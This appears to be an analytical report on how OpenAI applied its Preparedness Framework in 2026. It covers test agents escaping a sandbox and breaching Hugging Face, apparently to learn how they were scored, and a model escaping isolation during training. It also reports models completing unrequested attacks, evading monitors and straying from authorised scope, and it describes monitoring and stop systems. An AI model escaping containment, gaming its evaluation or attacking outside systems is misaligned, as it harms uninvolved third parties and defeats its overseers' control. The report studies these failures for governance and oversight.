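California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so it matters a great deal what the framework says to do when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if a model reached Critical, the higher of its two levels of dangerous ability, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had published no such standard by August 2026, when it first suspected that a model had reached that level. By then, other OpenAI models had already done harm during a test, before any release.

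### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents (models that use software tools to act on their own) were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

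Such tests are among the riskiest things a developer does with a model. To find out the worst a model can do, the developer has to weaken its refusals, switch off its misuse classifiers, and tell it to attack something. In risk management terms, the developer removes much of the treatment to measure inherent risk. Isolation and monitoring are then almost all that protects everyone else. In July the isolation failed and the monitoring was not running. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

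OpenAI's framework also required less protection at this stage than at release. OpenAI's recent models had reached the High level in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework required safeguards against misalignment only before "large-scale internal deployment". The test was large, with 1,200 agents, but staff could reasonably have thought that "deployment" meant use in the company's own work. On that reading, the framework required these safeguards for an agent that wrote code for an OpenAI engineer but not for a test agent instructed to break into computers.

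OpenAI had published a warning about this danger 15 months before the breach. In its entry for High cyber ability, it wrote that a model that can act for long periods without direction, and can bypass sandboxes or monitoring, "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

### Who had accepted the risk of the test?

Somebody presumably approved the test, but OpenAI has not named anyone who accepted the risk that the agents would get out. Before the breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest because they can combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and networks. NIST suggests ranking risks this way under MANAGE 1.2. But a cyber test also combines a capable model with tools, and by leaving such tests unmonitored, OpenAI accepted their risk by default. Because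 OpenAI had underestimated the model, it may not have recorded any risk for someone to accept.

Requiring a signed risk acceptance might have helped here too. An executive who had to sign for 1,200 agents attempting cyberattacks without live monitoring would probably have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed, and learned that nobody would notice the failure.

OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards it was already using for its customers in July would have stopped the agents. The company also replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

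Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the activity. Responding within an hour is quick enough to stop agents that need 30 hours for an attack. It would be too slow if later agents worked 30 times as fast, so OpenAI will have to keep shortening the response time.

### From "cannot rule out" to release in four weeks

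Astra was not involved in the July breach. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It continued developing Astra, pausing only the internal work that did not yet meet its stricter controls. These included isolated testing environments, limited access to networks and tools, and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent.

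On 18 August OpenAI attributed a broader slowdown to both the breach and the findings about Astra. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements, but a significant number of tasks were waiting for more secure environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work to those environments first.

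The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI wrote a second version using 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also discovered new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

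OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its suspicion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a launch to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

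### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI could argue that it met the condition for ending the halt, which was to specify Critical safeguards and security controls, because it had a list of stricter controls on the day it announced its suspicion. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish what it specifies or have anyone outside the company check it. On this reading, a company could end the halt quickly by writing a list.

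OpenAI could also argue that the rule did not apply until 1 September, because a model that might be Critical does not yet count as Critical. That argument fits poorly with OpenAI's usual practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule this out.

On a stricter reading, a Critical standard means something like Appendix C, which covers High models. OpenAI had not published an equivalent for Critical models by August, so on this reading all further work on Astra should have stopped until it had one.

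The closest thing to a Critical standard in OpenAI's announcements is a short passage in *Path to Astra*. It says safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or from carrying out whole attacks on such targets. Safeguards must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model, as a second layer behind "a very high standard for alignment". The passage sets no pass mark for either requirement and omits theft of the weights, although the halt rule required security controls as well as safeguards. The announcement does not name anyone who approved the standard.

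OpenAI published these requirements in the same announcement in which it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so outsiders could not compare the model with the standard before they knew the result.

The stricter reading seems closer to the rule's purpose. The best time to write a safety standard is before anybody knows which model it will delay or how much the delay will cost. OpenAI had nearly 16 months to write one under those conditions. A company that writes the standard in under four weeks, with a valuable model almost ready, is likely to choose one the model can meet.

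OpenAI's delay can reasonably be defended because it let the company use what it had learned from the July breach. A standard from April 2025 might have relied heavily on sandboxes, and the breach showed how badly that could go wrong. But OpenAI could also have published a draft in 2025 and revised it in August, so readers could see whether it became stricter or weaker.

The rule may still have had some effect. OpenAI told the public and paused part of the work within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical. A company with no threshold would have had less reason to do either so quickly.

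### The remaining risk

OpenAI's statement of the remaining risk mostly concerns jailbreaks and the difficulty of monitoring Astra's reasoning. In the jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent, so Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as often.

This doesn't show that the remaining risk fell, because Astra is also much better at hacking. If each successful jailbreak of Astra enabled ten times as much harm as one of Sol, the total harm from successful jailbreaks would roughly double. Other safeguards would stop some of it, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how much.

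OpenAI was more confident about Astra's own behaviour. It built "honeypot" tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the July breach, and recorded whether a model tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. (The launch page gives 48 per cent for Sol on what appears to be the same kind of test.) OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

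Outside testers got a more worrying result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the institute had also tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber classifiers off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

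Astra looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but much more dangerous in the institute's. Ability may explain part of the difference, since the institute counted completed attacks and a model that is better at hacking completes more of the attacks it starts. OpenAI had also focused Astra's training on respecting security restrictions, which its honeypot tests measured. Astra scored zero on those tests, which is encouraging, but it still behaved badly in a different test.

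### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, another OpenAI model got out of its isolated environment during training. It exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

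OpenAI had tightened its isolation in August to prevent a single failure from opening a route to the internet, but about a month later one configuration error opened one. The monitoring worked, and staff could investigate while the run was still going, whereas in July OpenAI had to work out days later what its agents had done.

Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In an account of its safety process published on 18 November, OpenAI also said that it had held the model back.

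OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which crossed the highest threshold, but withheld GPT-6.1 because the model did not follow instructions. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 was based on the model's behaviour, while OpenAI's High and Critical levels measure only capability. The framework lists following instructions among the claims OpenAI might make about a model, but does not say how well a model must follow them.

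The public could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI published the system card for a successor, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, about seven weeks after the report.

### Stopping a model and approving its work

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research tasks. Every task has an identifier, and the software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces more output. When someone stops a task, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are blocked until it works again. OpenAI already applied this last rule to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

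Any task in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. This fills a gap in the safety case guidelines that OpenAI had published on 28 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that those guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The guidelines recommend, for example, that developers keep uneditable records of agents' actions and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training must stop. But the July breach happened in an evaluation, so guidelines for training alone might not have applied to it.

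The approved safety case is the part of OpenAI's research process most similar to a federal agency's authorization, because staff need it before the work can start. It is unclear who approves the safety case or whether that person must accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI still relies on different safeguards once its staff start using a model. They may give the model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, so isolation offers much less protection. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. Both are harder to rely on if a more capable model can sometimes evade the monitors, as OpenAI found with Astra.

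### The responses in NIST's terms

Most of OpenAI's decisions fit one of NIST's four responses to risk, and the reviews and safety cases are closer to documentation.

| What OpenAI did | Type of response | Risk that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some training for two weeks and held its largest run until 28 August | Avoid | Smaller-scale training continued |
| Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September | Avoid | The risk returned, in reduced form, on 1 October |
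| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Avoid | GPT-6 Astra stayed in use |
| Isolated its research environments more strictly | Mitigate | A configuration error defeated the isolation in September |
| Monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its stronger models | Mitigate | Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to |
| Built Control Room | Mitigate | Someone or something must first notice a problem |
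| Required safety cases and reviews between stages | Document | A well-written case can still be wrong |
| Restarted training and released Astra | Accept | All the risk that the safeguards did not remove |

OpenAI publicised its pauses, but it also accepted risk each time it ended one. On 28 August it decided that the new safeguards were good enough to restart its largest run, and on 1 October it made a similar decision about its most capable models. Its announcements describe the new controls in some detail but do not present either restart as a decision to accept the remaining risk. A record of that decision would be more useful than the length of the pause, because it would state what evidence convinced the company.

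None of the responses in the table transfers risk to another party. In July, however, Hugging Face bore part of the loss without having agreed to.

### The new framework that OpenAI promised

On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during both training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said the bigger test was whether the next version would make the emergency measures permanent requirements.

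No new version was publicly known by early December, three and a half months later. OpenAI's page of safety announcements, *Safety*, listed Control Room as its latest post on 10 November. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed the new model under the tracked categories of the 2025 framework and included tests for Critical ability in biology and cybersecurity.

The 2025 version, including its instruction to halt, therefore still seems to be in force. That instruction covers biological weapons and self-improving AI as well as cybersecurity, and OpenAI has not announced a Critical standard for either of the first two. If its next model crosses one of those thresholds, the company will again have to decide what to require while the model is on hold.

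OpenAI has spread its new rules across several posts. The monitoring requirements date from 18 August, the passage on Critical cyber safeguards from 1 September, the training guidelines from 28 September, Control Room from 9 November, and the account of reviews between stages from 18 November. To know the rules, an employee must read all of these alongside the framework and work out which takes precedence. The posts may also bind OpenAI less firmly than the framework does, because California requires OpenAI to follow its framework and it is doubtful that every safety post counts as part of it.

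At the end of November, OpenAI proposed an industry-wide rule. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

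The principle is similar to the one behind OpenAI's halt rule. A common standard would remove one reason for leniency, since a careful company would no longer fall behind a careless one. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. The proposal also relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect some improvements in reasoning. If each developer could still define "sufficient" after its model had reached a threshold, the industry would have the problem OpenAI had with Astra.

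### Anthropic's incidents and pauses

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported three victims and incidents going back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

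OpenAI's written rules at the time required it to halt at the Critical level, while in February Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause. Yet both companies stopped some of their riskiest work for a few weeks, tightened their controls and carried on.

This suggests that OpenAI's instruction to halt made little difference, but the evidence is weak because the events differed and both companies were under public pressure. OpenAI might have paused less without the rule, and Anthropic might have paused longer if it had kept its pledge. OpenAI's threshold probably had more influence on disclosure, because the company announced its concern about Astra before the model had harmed anyone.

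### Evidence from outside the companies

Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the developers. OpenAI chose the honeypot tests, ran the replay of the July breach and selected the results to publish. The replay is limited evidence that the new monitoring works, because OpenAI designed the monitoring after studying that breach. The alert of 20 September is better evidence because nobody had planned the incident. But it is only one success, and an escape that the monitors missed would not appear in the record.

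METR's investigation and the British institute's tests are valuable for this reason, but they mainly concern what the models did. They provide less evidence of what OpenAI's leaders knew when they approved the July test, restarted training or released Astra.

California's lawsuit may eventually produce the best evidence yet of who accepted these risks and what they knew. ITPro reports that the Hugging Face breach is one of the 80 incidents the state alleges. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask for internal emails, risk assessments and approvals.
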